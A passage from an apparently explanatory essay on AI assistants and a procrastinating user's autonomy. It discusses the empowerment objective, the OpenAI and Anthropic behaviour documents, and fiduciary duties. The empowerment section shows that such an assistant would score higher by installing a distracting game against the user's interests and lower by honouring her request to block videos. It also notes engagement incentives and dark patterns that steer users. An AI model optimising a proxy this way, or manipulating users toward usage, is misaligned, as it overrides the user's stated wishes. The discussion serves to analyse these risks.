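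log [ P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s) ]

The top of the fraction is the probability of the later situation given what she does now, and the bottom is its probability without knowing what she does. If her actions make no difference, the two are equal and the logarithm is 0. The assistant tries to maximise this quantity over time, giving more weight to the near future.

Nobody can list every future situation, so Myers and colleagues train neural networks, one with the person's action as an input and one without it, to tell which situations actually followed a given moment. The difference between their outputs estimates how much the action affected what followed, and the assistant is rewarded according to this estimate.

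The tests used simulated people. In a grid where a person walks to a goal and the assistant can move blocks, the method did about as well as the 2020 method with two blocks and much better with five or more. In three layouts of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, it scored 72, 8.4 and 91, while an assistant that moved at random scored 59, 6.0 and 69. An assistant that tried to infer the cook's aims did about as well as the random one in two layouts and much worse in the third, so outscoring it is poor evidence against inferring aims in general.

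Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough horizon, high empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward across the aims people might have. The proof assumes that all aims are equally likely and that people's only mistakes are random slips, so it doesn't cover someone with present bias.

In the researcher's case, the draft, the videos and the chat are already one tap away. The table gives her empowerment in bits for a single evening, assuming each activity leads to a recognisably different future. All figures except those in the first row are illustrative.

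| Evening | Videos | Draft | Chat | New game | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 70% | 20% | 10% | – | 1.16 |
| Assistant suggests the draft | 63% | 28% | 9% | – | 1.25 |
| Assistant blocks videos at her request | – | 67% | 33% | – | 0.92 |
| Assistant installs a game | 60% | 15% | 10% | 15% | 1.60 |
| She reliably writes | 5% | 90% | 5% | – | 0.57 |

The assistant's score on this measure rises slightly if it suggests the draft. But the score would rise most if it installed a game that takes evenings away from the draft, and would fall if it granted her request for a block. If she stopped procrastinating completely, her empowerment would halve, because her evenings would become predictable.

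A longer horizon reduces this problem. Finishing the paper may open up jobs and collaborations, which the measure would count. But it would count them as options whether or not she cared about them, and a game opens up options too. Myers and colleagues acknowledge the general problem with the example of a couple who decide to have a child. The couple will have fewer choices of holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages them from having a child for that reason.

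Empowerment suits people whose obstacles are external. It is also a sensible default when an assistant has no idea what its user wants. But the researcher's obstacle is her own behavior, and last week she asked for fewer options.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they aim for

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. The new version has five core values, of which faithfulness to human intent is the foundation. Another is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

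*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contains the passages closest to the researcher's evening. OpenAI rejects a model that follows instructions only literally or optimises for immediate approval. It also rejects one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which it considers a form of paternalism. The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant facts, overlooked consequences or a chance to think. If a user is about to send an angry email they might regret, the model can point that out, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would decide as "a decision the user has already made".

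That is nearly the distinction between predicting what a user would endorse and having permission to act on it. For "not tonight", it suggests the assistant should mention the deadline and then comply. This settles less of the case than it seems to, because the researcher has given two instructions. OpenAI's chain of command ranks the company above developers and developers above users, but both instructions come from the same user. A model could follow either Wednesday's instruction or last week's and be faithful to her intent. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

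OpenAI gave a reason for its caution in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026). It argued that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would end up ruling on morality on a very broad scale. The argument is about society, but it applies almost as strongly to judging what is good for millions of individual users in their private lives.

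In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. The constitution relies more on explaining reasons and less on rules, and Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Anthropic wants Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic, and to respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. It wants people to return to Claude only as they would to a friend who cares about them, because they get real value from it and not out of compulsion.

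Anthropic's test for whether reliance is acceptable is whether the user would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, in which case relying on Claude is fine. Relying on Claude may not be fine if the user has said that she wants to improve her own skills. This test would help the student who has ChatGPT do the homework but wants to learn the subject, if the student has said so or the assistant can reasonably infer it.

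Although the two companies start from different principles, their models would probably handle Wednesday evening in much the same way, by reminding the user and then complying. Anthropic's wording gives the model more reason to bring up last week's request, while OpenAI's gives it more reason to drop the subject. Both documents state aims, which the companies' models may not achieve.

### Duties of loyalty and the pull of usage

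A published aim also binds only its author, who can revise it. Some lawyers and computer scientists want the law to give AI assistants duties like those of doctors, lawyers and trustees. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) explain that a fiduciary has a legal duty to act with loyalty and care towards the person it serves. Loyalty means putting that person's interests above its own, and care means doing the job to a proper standard.

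The law imposes these duties when one side has far more knowledge and power than the other and no contract could cover every situation in advance. A patient, for example, can't list what the surgeon should do in every emergency. Both conditions hold for an assistant that watches its user's screen and acts for her. Her consent is a weak safeguard, since few people read the terms they agree to. Benthall and Shekman add that a system trained to maximise a metric such as clicks can learn to present choices in a way that draws uninformed consent, even if nobody designed it to.

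They list duties that other scholars have proposed for AI assistants:

- The assistant has no conflicts of interest.
- Its objective functions are transparent, so users can find out what it is trying to maximise.
- It clearly indicates potential conflicts.
- It asks its user for input when it should.

For systems that influence people, they add a duty to eliminate dark patterns, designs that trick or pressure people into choices. When they wrote, it was legally unsettled whether any of this applied to assistants. The European Union had gone furthest in a related area. Its Data Governance Act requires companies that manage people's data on their behalf to act in those people's best interests, and forbids them from basing their prices on how much a customer uses their other services.

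Transparency about objectives would help the researcher. If SleepWalk had to disclose that its forecaster learns to match her habits, she would know not to treat its suggestions as advice. Loyalty to her best interests is harder to apply, because somebody has to decide what those interests are. Trust law often uses an expert standard, such as the rule that trustees must invest prudently, which replaces the beneficiaries' individual preferences with what experts think sound. Most people are happy with that for a pension. An expert standard for how people spend their evenings would bring back the judgement that Sugden objected to, and it might lead an assistant to send the lawyer back to her contract when she is sensibly waiting for amendments.

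An assistant that is loyal to its user can still slowly reinforce the user's habits, because this can happen without any conflict of interest. Preventing it is more a matter of care than of loyalty. A careful company could test for this effect by withholding suggestions from a random group of consenting users for a few weeks and checking whether their habits, and what they say they want, diverge from those of other users.

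An assistant's loyalty to its user matters more when the company earns more the longer people stay. Carroll and colleagues show that unwanted influence is hard to avoid even for a developer who cares only about users' welfare, and they warn that real developers have strong economic incentives that often conflict with that welfare. If advertising paid for the researcher's assistant, an evening she spent watching videos would earn the company more than one when she wrote for two hours and went to bed. A flat subscription weakens that incentive, but the company still needs her to feel each month that she uses the assistant enough to keep paying.

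Features that help people stop are the most at risk. In Sugden's example, a betting firm gave its customers a button that did what they asked, then complained that the button was hurting its profits.
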